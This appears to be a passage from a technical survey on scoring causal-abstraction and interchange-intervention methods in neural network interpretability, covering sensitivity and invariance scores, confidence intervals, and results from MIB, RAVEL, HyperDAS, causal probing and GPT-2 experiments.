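Exact matching doesn't work for every causal model. For indirect object identification, *MIB* uses a causal model that predicts the difference between the two names' logits. A network will almost never match that difference exactly, so the benchmark reports mean squared error instead.

A measure that takes the size of the difference into account can give a lower score than one that only checks whether the outputs match. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, tested simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits. The test swapped the same randomly chosen units in the original and the simplified network, then compared their outputs. When each unit had a 50% chance of being swapped, the two networks predicted the same digit in 67.4% of cases. A score based on their full output probabilities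 was 0.578, because two networks can choose the same digit with different confidence. When the chance was 20% or less, the choice of measure made no detectable difference.

Third, exact matching excludes answers that merely contain the correct letter somewhere in a longer text. Chang and colleagues report that, in the multiple-choice task, *MIB* checks whether the model's continuation contains the expected letter with a space before it. If the expected answer is A and the model writes "B. A banana is yellow", this rule counts the answer as correct, even though the model chose B.

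Chang and colleagues consider this too lenient. They take the token with the highest logit in the whole vocabulary, remove any spaces around it, convert it to upper case and require the result to be exactly the expected letter. This still treats "c" and "C" as the same answer, but it rejects anything longer than one letter. If they had compared only the four option letters, a model broken by the swap would still have been right about a quarter of the time by chance.

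Their rule is more lenient in one respect, since it accepts a letter with no space before it. But the *MIB* rule will usually give the higher score, so results for the same method aren't directly comparable between the two papers.

### How the mix of pairs affects the score

Let q be the share of pairs that are sensitivity pairs, $|D_S|/|D|$. The output matches the label on $|D_S| \cdot S$ sensitivity pairs and $|D_I| \cdot I$ invariance pairs, so

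$$A = \frac{|D_S| \, S + |D_I| \, I}{|D|} = qS + (1-q)I$$

Sites with very different S and I scores can have the same A. If 10% of the pairs are sensitivity pairs, a site with an S of 0.4 and an I of 1 has an A of 0.04 + 0.90 = 0.94. If 90% are sensitivity pairs, a site with an S of 1 and an I of 0.4 also has an A of 0.94. The first site usually fails to change the answer when it should, while the second usually changes the answer when it shouldn't.

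A reader who knows q can at least work out how low each score could be. S is lowest if all the errors were on sensitivity pairs, and I is lowest if they were all on invariance pairs:

$$S \geq 1 - \frac{1-A}{q}, \qquad I \geq 1 - \frac{1-A}{1-q}$$

If A is 0.94 and q is 0.1, the lowest possible value is 0.93 for I and 0.4 for S. If q is 0.5, the lowest possible value is 0.88 for both. On random pairs in hierarchical equality, q is 0.0198, so a swap with no effect scores 0.9802, and A would have to be at least 0.998 to guarantee an S of at least 0.9.

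Published descriptions don't always make q clear. In the two-digit addition task in *MIB*, half of the sources are random, and about half of those change the carry. The paper is inconsistent about whether the other half of the sources change it. If they never do, q is about 0.25 and a swap with no effect would have an A of about 0.75. If they always do, q is about 0.75 and the same swap would have an A of about 0.25.

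We can also write the formula as

$$A = I + q(S - I)$$

which shows that the mix has no effect when S and I are equal. In particular, a swap that is right on every pair has an A of 1 whatever the mix. The reverse is also true: if the set includes both kinds of pair, A can only be 1 if both scores are 1. So the mix matters only if at least one score is imperfect, and it matters more the further apart they are. If both scores are at least 0.99, changing q can change A by at most 0.01. At the other extreme, a swap with an S of 0 and an I of 1 has an A of 1 − q, which says nothing about the site.

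### What an equal-weight average can detect

Chang and colleagues report the equal-weight average, which is the value A would have if q were 0.5. Machine learning researchers use the same average for yes-or-no classifiers and call it balanced accuracy.

A test of $Z_{WX}$ in hierarchical equality illustrates what exact counterfactual accuracy can detect. The test uses coin-toss pairs, where the four kinds of pair are equally common. The table shows how often each swap gives the right answer on each kind of pair.

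| Swap | Only $Z_{WX}$ changes | Both change | Only $Z_{YZ}$ changes | Neither changes | S | I | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct swap of $Z_{WX}$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No effect | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **0.5** |
| Always flips the answer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **0.5** |
| Whole state | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.5** |
| Swap of $Z_{YZ}$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.5** |

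All four wrong swaps have an average of 0.5, so the average shows that each is wrong but can't distinguish between them. S and I identify the swap with no effect and the one that always flips the answer, but to distinguish the whole-state swap from the swap of $Z_{YZ}$, a researcher has to look at the two kinds of sensitivity pair separately. A network that guessed at random would also have an S and an I of about 0.5, but it would score about 0.5 on all four kinds of pair.

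A swap with no effect averages 0.5 on any task where the network answers every base input correctly and changing the variable always changes the correct answer, so readers can easily mistake an average of 0.5 for partial success. Calculating S + I − 1 corrects for this, giving 0 for a swap with no effect and 1 for a perfect swap. The equivalent measure for medical tests is called Youden's index. On the adder, the simplest version of Chang and colleagues' method averaged 0.767, which is about 0.53 on this scale.

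In their multiple-choice experiment, the average includes only sensitivity pairs, so a swap with no effect would score 0. An average of 0.767 there would mean something quite different from 0.767 on the adder.

Averaging over several variables can also hide a complete failure. If the swap for one equality variable is perfect and the swap for the other has no effect, the average over all four test sets is 0.75. In the adder, perfect swaps for two of the three tested carries and a swap with no effect for the third would average 0.83.

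### The average, the minimum and the harmonic mean

Two other ways to combine S and I give more weight to the lower score. One is to report the minimum of the two. The other is the harmonic mean, which machine learning researchers know from the F1 score:

$$H = \frac{2SI}{S + I}$$

| S | I | Average | Minimum | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
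| 0.4 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

A high score on one test can make up for a low score on the other in the average, but only partly in the harmonic mean and not at all in the minimum. The minimum and the harmonic mean both give 0 to a swap with no effect, which seems right. But they give 0.5 to the whole-state swap and to the swap of the wrong variable in hierarchical equality, although the claims behind those swaps are just as false. A reader who sees a minimum of 0.5 can't tell whether a site is halfway to passing or holds a different variable.

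The minimum is useful for setting a threshold, because a minimum of at least 0.9 means the site scored at least 0.9 on both tests. It's less useful for ranking sites, because it doesn't depend on the higher score. It also tends to be slightly too low in small samples. If the true S and I are both 0.9 and a researcher measures each on 200 pairs, the lower of the two measurements will be about 0.888 on average. The harmonic mean is harder to interpret than the others, because it isn't a share of any set of pairs.

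If a paper needs a single number, the equal-weight average of S and I is probably the best choice, because it is simple and has a known value for a swap with no effect. But the paper should also give S and I for each variable, because readers can't recover them from the average alone. With both values, readers can calculate the minimum, the harmonic mean or the value of A for any mix of pairs.

The paper should also state the matching rule and the number of pairs of each kind. It helps to include scores for a swap with no effect and a whole-state swap on the same pairs. When other variables change on some of the pairs, a breakdown like the one for hierarchical equality is worth the extra space.

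### Sampling error

Chang and colleagues test each variable in the multiple-choice task on 200 pairs. If a site is right on 180 of them, S is 0.90, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{200}} \approx 0.021$$

or about 2.1 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.85 to 0.94. If a second method scored 0.93 on a different 200 pairs, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.028, so the gap of 0.03 could easily be due to chance. Testing both methods on the same pairs usually gives a more precise comparison, because some pairs are hard for both.

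For the equal-weight average, with $n_S$ sensitivity pairs and $n_I$ invariance pairs, the standard error is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{S(1-S)}{n_S} + \frac{I(1-I)}{n_I}}$$

A large invariance set therefore can't make up for a small sensitivity set. If S is 0.9 on 20 pairs, the standard error of the average is at least 0.034, even with a million invariance pairs.

The plus-or-minus figures in Chang and colleagues' results are standard deviations over five or ten runs with different random seeds, so they measure how much the score varies from run to run. A small standard deviation doesn't mean that 200 pairs were enough, especially if the runs share test pairs.

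These calculations also assume that the researcher decided on the number of pairs in advance. In practice, people often check the score after 100 pairs, then after 500, and stop when it looks good enough. Each check is another opportunity for a lucky result. Asiaee recommends confidence sequences, which give an interval $C_n$ after every pair. The probability that all of these intervals contain the true score θ is at least 1 − δ, where δ is usually 0.05:

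$$P\big(\theta \in C_n \text{ for every } n \geq 1\big) \geq 1 - \delta$$

The simplest version uses Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a margin of error for a fixed number of pairs n. To allow for repeated checks, it replaces δ with a smaller value $\delta_n$ after each pair:

$$\text{margin} = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

The values of $\delta_n$ add up to δ, so the chance that any of the intervals is wrong stays below 5%. For 200 pairs, the margin is 0.096 with a single check and 0.19 with unlimited checks. With the wider margin, a measured score of 0.90 is consistent with a true score as low as 0.71.

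The margins are this wide because Hoeffding's inequality ignores how much the results vary, and a site that is nearly always right has results that vary very little. A second version takes advantage of this. For each possible true score m, imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that the results will differ from m. After n pairs, the gambler has

$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \big(1 + \lambda_t (Y_t - m)\big)$$

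where $Y_t$ is 1 if the output matched the label on pair t and 0 if it didn't, and $\lambda_t$ is a stake based on the earlier results. If m is the true score, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 5%. The researcher can therefore rule out any m for which that happens.

Asiaee compared the two versions on the handwritten digit network, with a 10% chance of swapping each unit. One simplified network agreed with the original on 99.0% of swaps. Showing that the true agreement rate was at least 90% took 1,141 swaps with Hoeffding's inequality and 64 with the betting method. Showing that it was at least 95% took 6,888 swaps with Hoeffding's inequality and 252 with the betting method. Even an exact copy of the original network needed 64 swaps to pass the 90% threshold with the betting method. With a single check planned in advance, 29 agreements in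 a row would be enough to pass that threshold with 95% confidence.

Searching over many sites causes a similar problem. In Gemma-2-2B, the full DAS search by Chang and colleagues covers 26 layers and 10 subspace sizes, or 260 candidates for each variable, and the best score is likely to be partly luck. One remedy is to divide δ by 260, which increases the Hoeffding margin for 200 pairs and a single check from 0.096 to 0.15. Chang and colleagues instead test the selected site on new pairs, so the ordinary interval is valid for the final score.

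None of this helps if the measure is poor. With the betting method, a researcher could probably use several hundred random pairs to establish, correctly, that a swap with no effect has an A above 95% on hierarchical equality. Asiaee therefore recommends stating which inputs and interventions a score covers, and says that a precise estimate doesn't show whether the measure captures the mechanism.

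### Testing the measure against known failures

One way to judge a measure is to apply it to explanations known to be right or wrong. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) did this with more than 30 measures in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*. They used ten systems, including a simulated gas, a microprocessor and a small transformer. Each came with an accepted high-level explanation and with deliberately broken versions of the system or the explanation. Measures based on interventions did best overall, but IIA detected only two of six subtle errors that the researchers built into small artificial systems.

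They give two general reasons why IIA can miss errors. It compares only the final outputs, so the intermediate variables may behave wrongly without affecting the score. It also assumes that the parts of the system outside the explanation are irrelevant. Their own measure, the causal abstraction error, sets variables in the explanation to chosen values, sets the corresponding parts of the system to match, and averages the difference in the results. In some trials it also adds random noise to the supposedly irrelevant parts, and any change this causes counts as an error. The measure detected all six errors, while a version without the noise missed two.

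Méloux and colleagues designed both the new measure and the six errors, so its perfect record is less impressive than it sounds. It also requires more information than IIA, because the researcher must specify which activations correspond to each value of a variable, whereas a swap only requires copying them from another run. Still, the errors that IIA missed are a problem for A however one weights S and I, because both scores depend on the same swaps and outputs.

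They also measured how many interventions it takes to detect a rare error. They built transformers that rank the numbers in a list, and tested an explanation that is wrong only when the first number is the smallest. In a list of length ℓ this happens with probability 1/ℓ, and detecting the error reliably took about 2.5ℓ interventions. The number of interventions depended on how rare the error was, not on the size of the network.

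If an error occurs on a share p of random pairs, a researcher needs to test about 3/p pairs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In hierarchical equality, 0.04% of random pairs change both equality variables, so it takes about 7,600 random pairs to have the same chance of including one that does.

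## What have experiments found when both kinds of pair are scored?

Few researchers have published S and I separately. Chang and colleagues do so for hierarchical equality, one of their three tasks. Other groups have measured similar quantities under different names. Their work covers more methods and larger models, but their definitions differ in ways that affect how to interpret the results.

### How PLOT finds a site

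DAS learns a subspace within a layer that the researcher picks, so finding the best site means training it again for every layer and subspace size. Chang and colleagues' method, PLOT, instead looks for sites where a swap affects the network's output in the same way that swapping the variable affects the causal model's output.

1. Swap each variable in the causal model on a set of pairs, and record how the output changes.
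2. Swap each candidate site in the network on the same pairs, and record how the network's output changes.
3. Match the two sets of records by optimal transport. Each variable gets a weight for every site, which tends to be higher when the two records are more alike.
4. For each variable, keep the K sites with the highest weights, rescale those weights to add up to 1, and swap the sites together at a strength λ.
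5. Try several values of K and λ on separate pairs, and keep the most accurate combination.

If the chosen sites are all in one layer, the swap replaces the base activations with

$$h(b) + \lambda \sum_{j} w_j\, W_j W_j^{\top}\big(h(s) - h(b)\big)$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of site j and the columns of $W_j$ are its directions. In large networks, PLOT can work in two stages, matching whole layers or time steps first and then smaller parts of the best one.

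Invariance pairs already affect this search. When both inputs in a pair give the variable the same value, swapping that value in the causal model doesn't change the model's output, so a site is a worse match if swapping there changes the network's output on that pair.

### Hierarchical equality: all four scores

Chang and colleagues ran PLOT and DAS with ten random seeds on a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons each. PLOT's candidate sites were the 48 individual neurons. Each test set had 1,000 pairs, and the table gives the mean and standard deviation over the ten runs.

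| Test set | PLOT | DAS |
|---|---|---|
| $Z_{WX}$, sensitivity | 0.9923 ± 0.0155 | 0.9938 ± 0.0041 |
| $Z_{WX}$, invariance | 0.9988 ± 0.0026 | 0.9998 ± 0.0004 |
| $Z_{YZ}$, sensitivity | 0.9913 ± 0.0190 | 0.9934 ± 0.0047 |
| $Z_{YZ}$, invariance | 0.9901 ± 0.0209 | 0.9999 ± 0.0003 |

PLOT and DAS both pass the two tests. The largest gap between their scores is about 0.01, on the invariance set for $Z_{YZ}$, and PLOT's scores there vary enough between runs that the gap could be due to chance. PLOT took about 4 seconds per run, and DAS took about 184.

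The separate scores show that DAS and PLOT differ in where they make errors. About 98% of DAS's few errors are on sensitivity pairs, where the swap failed to flip the answer. PLOT's errors are more evenly divided, with about 40% on invariance pairs.

Chang and colleagues don't say how often the other equality variable changes within each test set, so these scores alone don't rule out a site that holds only the final answer. But neither method is likely to have picked such a site, because it would have been right on only half of the pairs used to choose settings.

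### Binary addition: one average for six scores

For the adder, Chang and colleagues report only the equal-weight average of six scores (S and I for each of the three internal carries). They ran each method with five seeds. Some versions of PLOT search blocks of neurons, while others search principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. The last column shows how low one of the six scores could be if the other five were perfect.

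| Method | Average | Seconds | Lowest possible single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLOT, one stage, neurons | 0.767 | 24.6 | 0 |
| PLOT, two stages, neurons | 0.792 | 20.1 | 0 |
| PLOT, one stage, principal components | 0.900 | 24.7 | 0.40 |
| PLOT, two stages, principal components | 0.936 | 20.4 | 0.62 |
| PLOT to choose the time step, then DAS | 0.991 | 15.2 | 0.95 |
| DAS at every time step | 0.991 | 54.7 | 0.95 |

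The missing breakdown hardly matters for DAS, because a large failure would have pulled the average below 0.991. But an average of 0.767 could come from an S of 0.53 and a perfect I, or the reverse. It could also come from perfect swaps for two carries and nearly useless ones for the third.

It is also unclear why principal components do better than neurons. In the run that Chang and colleagues illustrate, the two-stage search chose 8, 16 and 8 neurons for the three carries, but only 1, 2 and 1 principal components. Smaller sites probably copy less of the sum bits, which would raise I. The principal components might also transfer the carry more reliably, which would raise S.

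The lowest published average, 0.767, is much higher than the average for whole-state swaps over all 65,536 ordered pairs. In the same run, the one-stage search over neurons chose the whole state for every carry. At full strength and the correct time steps, whole-state swaps have an S of 0.33 to 0.37 and an I of 0.60 to 0.62 over all pairs, for an average of about 0.49. The other runs may have found better sites, or a different strength may have helped. The test pairs may also be easier than average, since many of the single-bit flips leave the relevant state unchanged.

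### Multiple choice: sensitivity only

In their multiple-choice experiment with Gemma-2-2B, Chang and colleagues used only sensitivity pairs, both to choose settings and to test, contrary to their own recommendation. Both columns of scores below are therefore values of S, averaged over five seeds. The masking method learns which neurons or other features to swap.

| Method | S, position | S, letter | Minutes |
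|---|---|---|---|
| PLOT, one stage, neurons | 0.429 | 0.762 | 113 |
| PLOT, two stages, neurons | 0.763 | 0.903 | 49 |
| PLOT, two stages, principal components | 0.764 | 0.958 | 68 |
| Masking, principal components | 0.770 | 0.944 | 15 |
| PLOT to choose the layer, then DAS | 0.881 | 0.869 | 25 |
| DAS at every layer | 0.922 | 0.870 | 510 |

The letter scores don't include invariance pairs, so a swap can score well even if it copies everything. While choosing layers, Chang and colleagues also swapped the entire state at the last token. At layer 24, this scored between 0.965 and 0.985 for the letter, higher than any average in the table, including DAS's. The comparison is only rough because those scores come from the pairs used to choose settings. The main experiment limits most methods to half of a layer's 2,304 dimensions, which rules out copying the whole state but doesn't test what else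 the chosen half contains.

The position scores are more informative. A site that holds the letter gives the right answer when the source changes only the order of the colours, but the wrong answer when the source also changes the letters that label the options. If the test pairs contain about equal numbers of both kinds, such a site would score about 0.5 for the position, well below the 0.922 that DAS achieved. But the experiment does not test whether the answer stays the same when only the letters change.

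### RAVEL's Cause and Isolation scores

Huang and colleagues had scored two kinds of pair separately in 2024. RAVEL has five types of entity, such as cities and verbs, and 23 attributes in total. A method must find a site for one attribute, A, and swap it between two entities. The Cause score is the share of prompts about A on which the answer changes to the source entity's value. The Isolation score is the share of prompts about another attribute on which the answer stays the same, averaged over the other attributes. The overall score is

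$$\text{Disentangle}(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{Cause}(A) + \text{Isolation}(A)\big)$$

Cause and Isolation resemble S and I, but they sort the pairs by the question in the base prompt instead of by whether the variable changes. The table shows the difference for a site that supposedly holds a city's continent.

| Base prompt asks for | Source city | Correct answer after the swap | Kind of pair for the continent | RAVEL score |
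|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris's continent | Tokyo | Asia | Sensitivity | Cause |
| Paris's continent | Berlin | Europe | **Invariance** | **Cause** |
| Paris's language | Tokyo | French | **Sensitivity** | **Isolation** |
| Paris's language | Berlin | French | Invariance | Isolation |

The definition of Cause allows the two cities to have the same attribute value, so a swap with no effect can pass some Cause pairs. Many Isolation pairs are sensitivity pairs in which changing the variable shouldn't affect the output. Isolation therefore tests whether changing the continent leaves the language unchanged, whereas invariance (I) tests whether the output stays the same when the continent is unchanged.

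Huang and colleagues compared several methods on Llama2-7B, a 2023 language model, by swapping activations at the last token of the entity's name. The sparse autoencoder re-expresses the activations as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. The adversarial probe looks for the directions a probe needs to predict the attribute. The "both objectives" versions of masking and DAS train on Cause and Isolation together. The figures are percentages, averaged over the five entity types.

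| Method | Cause, new entities | Isolation, new entities | Average | Cause, new prompts | Isolation, new prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 53.1 | 25.8 | 39.5 | 53.8 | 24.4 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 29.2 | 67.9 | 48.6 | 32.0 | 61.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | 38.3 | 59.4 | 48.8 | 45.5 | 56.2 | 50.9 |
| Masking | 43.3 | 61.0 | 52.2 | 42.5 | 57.1 | 49.8 |
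| DAS | 47.7 | 65.2 | 56.5 | 63.5 | 51.1 | 57.3 |
| Masking, both objectives | 46.8 | 60.7 | 53.7 | 47.7 | 60.0 | 53.9 |
| DAS, both objectives | 32.5 | 87.8 | **60.1** | 48.2 | 83.0 | **65.6** |

Llama2-7B answered about 95% of the prompts correctly, so a swap with no effect would average about 48 if the two entities always differed in the attribute. On new entities, the sparse autoencoder and the adversarial probe scored barely higher than that. Principal components scored lower, as did copying the whole state, which averaged about 40.

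DAS with both objectives has the best average in both settings, and Huang and colleagues call it the state of the art. But on new entities it changes the target attribute less often than ordinary DAS, 32.5% of the time compared with 47.7%. If the methods were ranked by the harmonic mean of the two scores instead, ordinary DAS would lead on new entities, 55 to 47, and DAS with both objectives would lead on new prompts, 61 to 57.

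### HyperDAS

In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) improved on these results by training a second network to select the swap. This network takes a description such as "the country of a city" and the language model's activations on both prompts, then selects which tokens to swap between the prompts and which subspace to swap at those tokens. They tested it on Llama3-8B with slightly different data, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those for Llama2-7B.

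| Method | Mean Cause | Mean Isolation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS, both objectives | 64.4 | 87.4 | 76 |
| HyperDAS, one network per entity type | 72.5 | 96.8 | 85 |
| HyperDAS, symmetric, one network per entity type | 64.1 | 89.8 | 77 |
| HyperDAS, symmetric, one network for all types | **12.0** | 97.6 | 55 |

The ordinary version of HyperDAS has higher mean Cause and Isolation scores than DAS. For Nobel laureates and occupations, however, its Cause scores are within a point of those for DAS, so its advantage there comes entirely from Isolation.

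The symmetric versions use the same rule to choose tokens in the base and the source. When Sun and colleagues trained a single symmetric network on all types of entity, it ended up changing almost nothing. Although its average score was 55, its Cause score for Nobel laureates was only 2.0. Another variant, which swapped the whole activation vector at the chosen tokens instead of a subspace, had a Cause score of 0.8 and an Isolation score of 97.4 on cities. Copying the whole vector would have changed every attribute, so this variant had probably learned to avoid any swap that affected the answer.

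An early version of HyperDAS scored well on both kinds of pair without isolating any attribute. It had access to the base prompt's activations, which showed which attribute the prompt asked for, so it learned to swap when this was the target attribute and to do nothing otherwise. Sun and colleagues prevented this by hiding the part of the base prompt that names the attribute. Ordinary DAS can't switch the swap on and off in this way because it applies the same subspace to every pair.

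### Completeness and selectivity in causal probing

In causal probing, a researcher trains a probe to detect a property in a network's activations, then uses the probe to work out how to make them encode a different value of that property or none. The new activations are not copied from another input. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) judged such changes by their completeness, which is how fully they replace or remove the target property, and their selectivity, which is how little they affect other properties.

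They took both measurements with separate probes trained on different data. When the aim is to change the property to a given value,

$$\text{completeness} = 1 - \delta(\hat{P}, P^{*})$$

where $\hat{P}$ is the set of probabilities that the probe gives after the change, $P^{*}$ gives the intended value a probability of 1, and δ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two. If a researcher tries to make a singular subject plural and the probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.8, completeness is 0.8.

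For another property, selectivity is

$$\text{selectivity} = 1 - \frac{\delta(\hat{P}', P')}{m}$$

where $P'$ and $\hat{P}'$ are the probe's probabilities for that property before and after the change, and m is the largest value that δ could take. Suppose the probability that a different noun is plural falls from 0.9 to 0.6. Then δ is 0.3, m is 0.9 and selectivity is 0.67. Canby and colleagues combine the two measures by their harmonic mean, which they call reliability. Here it is 0.73. They chose the harmonic mean because doing nothing has perfect selectivity.

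S and I depend on what the rest of the network does with the altered activations, whereas completeness and selectivity depend on what a probe can decode from them. A site that the network does not use, such as $h_3$ in the small addition network, could therefore score perfectly on completeness and selectivity.

Selectivity doesn't use invariance pairs either, because the intervention is always meant to change or remove the target property. Selectivity measures whether other properties change as a side effect. Both measures give partial credit, so a probability of 0.8 counts as 0.8, not as a full success.

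Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door". The target property was whether the subject ("boy") is singular or plural, and the other property was the number of the noun just before the verb ("keys"). Every method traded completeness against selectivity, and none was reliable at every layer. Methods that changed the property to another value were far more reliable than methods that tried to erase it. Among the methods that changed the value, nonlinear ones did better in early and middle layers, and linear ones in later layers.

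*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) suggests that the trade-off may arise because a more powerful intervention changes the target property more completely but also does more damage to other properties. Still, the most reliable methods had the largest effects on BERT's answers, which suggests that the probes were measuring something the model uses, even though the definitions don't guarantee it.

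### Replacing facts in a robot's memory

Luo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, applied a similar comparison to vision-language-action systems, which control robots using camera images and written instructions. Some of these systems store records of what happened earlier. To test whether a robot uses a stored fact, Luo and colleagues replaced the record with another one that contained either the same fact or a different fact. They then compared how often each replacement changed the outcome of the task:

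$$\theta = \rho_{\text{different}} - \rho_{\text{same}}$$

Each ρ is the share of trials on which the outcome switched between success and failure, in either direction.

If the variable is the stored fact, a same-fact replacement is an invariance pair and a different-fact replacement is a sensitivity pair. The quantity $1 - \rho_{\text{same}}$ is close to I, except that it counts the original outcome as correct even when the robot failed. But $\rho_{\text{different}}$ isn't S, because it counts any change of outcome, including when the robot drops the object it was holding, and not only the change that the new fact implies, such as reaching for the object named in the new record.

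In an experiment by Luo and colleagues, robots had to remember a colour and could use records from a first attempt during a second. Repeating the second attempt exactly changed none of 388 outcomes. Changing stored numbers by the smallest amount the computer could represent changed 11.9% of outcomes, though part of this may come from the procedure for inserting the altered record. Replacing a record with one for a different colour had no clear additional effect over replacing it with one for the same colour. So the contents of memory affected what the robots did, but there was no clear evidence that the remembered colour did.

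This is weak evidence that the robots ignored the fact, because their success rate was near chance and the replacement record didn't reach every decision in 17% to 30% of trials. In a simpler experiment, a scripted rule read text records and chose where to look for an object, and only different-fact replacements changed its choice. The comparison can therefore detect when a system clearly uses a fact.

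The tiny numerical change is also a useful control for invariance tests. If a system gives a different outcome 12% of the time after a meaningless change, an I of 0.88 doesn't show that the site holds anything besides the variable. Researchers can run the same check on a network by adding very small random noise at the site and counting how often the output changes.

### Which methods fail which test

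DAS had different weaknesses in the two experiments, and the training pairs probably explain much of the difference. In hierarchical equality, nearly all of its errors were failures to change the answer. On RAVEL's new prompts, its Isolation score was lower than its Cause score. Chang and colleagues trained DAS on a mixture of sensitivity and invariance pairs, so it was penalised for changing answers that should have stayed the same. Huang and colleagues trained the ordinary version only to change the target attribute.

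These scores for two attributes, measured on verbs the methods hadn't trained on, show how far the training objective can shift the errors.

| Attribute | Training objective for DAS | Cause | Isolation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | Cause only | 92.0 | 11.9 | 52.0 |
| Past tense | Both | 1.2 | 88.4 | 44.8 |
| Third-person singular | Cause only | 85.8 | 13.6 | 49.7 |
| Third-person singular | Both | 2.5 | 85.4 | 44.0 |

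With the Cause objective alone, DAS changed almost everything about the verb. Adding the second objective made it change almost nothing and lowered its average score. This is probably because the model builds "kicked" and "kicks" from a single representation of "kick", so no subspace at that site contains one form without the other.

Site size has a similar effect. Huang and colleagues varied it from about 1% to about 50% of the available dimensions, and larger sites generally had higher Cause scores and lower Isolation scores. Swaps of whole states or large sets of principal components therefore tend to fail the invariance test. Sparse autoencoder features tended to fail the sensitivity test instead, with a Cause score of about 30% in both of RAVEL's settings.

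Some failures probably come from the network or the causal model, not from the method. All five supervised methods that Huang and colleagues tested had trouble separating a city's country from its language, and its latitude from its longitude. Swapping the subspace that DAS had learned for a city's continent changed the answer about its time zone 62% of the time. RAVEL counts this as a failure of Isolation, but most time zones in the dataset begin with the continent's name, as in "Europe/Moscow". A causal model that included this link would predict that changing the continent changes at least part of the time zone.

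## When do the two tests together give the wrong verdict?

A site can score 1 on both tests even though the network doesn't use it on ordinary inputs. This is because S and I measure what happens to the output after a swap, but don't show which route the change takes through the network. The tests can also reject a correct claim, for example when the network stores the variable in more than one place.

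### A perfect score at an unused site

Suppose Z is either −1 or +1, and a researcher claims that a site with two neurons represents it. The activations of the two neurons are z and d. On every input, z equals Z, but the rest of the network ignores it, and d is 0. The network also carries Z along another path, as a value c outside the site, and computes

$$\text{output} = \mathrm{sign}(c + 2d)$$

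Since d is always 0, the output is just the sign of c, and the site contributes nothing.

The researcher now swaps the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, which lies halfway between the two neurons. This adds half of the difference in z to both neurons, so d changes from 0 to $(Z(s) - Z(b))/2$. The network then computes

$$c + 2d = Z(b) + \big(Z(s) - Z(b)\big) = Z(s)$$

The output therefore equals the source's value of Z on every pair. It flips on sensitivity pairs, as it should, and stays the same on invariance pairs because the difference is zero. S and I are both 1, and more varied pairs wouldn't lower them, because z and c depend only on Z.

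The table shows other swaps for a base with Z = −1 and a source with Z = +1, where the label is +1. The last two columns give the scores over all pairs.

| What the swap replaces | z | d | c + 2d | Output | S | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 | **1** | **1** |
| z alone | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| d alone | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| The whole site | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
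| c, outside the site | −1 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron z differs between the inputs but can't affect the output, while d can affect the output but never differs between inputs. Swapping along the direction between z and d turns a difference in z into a change in d. This is an extreme case of the learned swaps that have a larger effect than swapping the whole state, because here swapping the whole state has no effect.

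### The interpretability illusion in GPT-2

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and called it an interpretability illusion. They call z causally disconnected and d dormant. They looked for the illusion in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, where the model has to finish a sentence with the name that appears only once.

The variable is whether the repeated name comes first or second in the opening clause. According to Wang and colleagues, the subject-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 write this information into the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output, and the name-mover heads in later layers use it. Layer 8 also contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that processes each text position separately. Wang and colleagues found that this MLP contributes little to the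 task.

This MLP has 3,072 neurons, and a matrix maps their activations to the 768 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the MLP's activation space therefore have no effect on anything later, so the MLP has many disconnected directions.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in the MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They trained on both invariance pairs, which have the names in the same order, and sensitivity pairs, which have the order reversed, but tested only on sensitivity pairs. The table gives S and the average share of the model's preference for the correct name that each swap removed. A share above 100% means the preference reversed on average.

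| What the swap replaces | Preference removed | S |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons in the MLP | −8% | 0.000 |
| DAS direction in the MLP | **46.7%** | 0.042 |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.002 |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 0.548 |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 0.748 |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 0.631 |

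Swapping the learned direction in the MLP removes almost half of the preference, but swapping the entire MLP slightly strengthens it. Most of the direction's effect also disappears without the disconnected part. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. (No part of the residual stream is disconnected from all later components, so for this check Makelov and colleagues removed the part that the name-mover heads ignore when they choose where to attend.)

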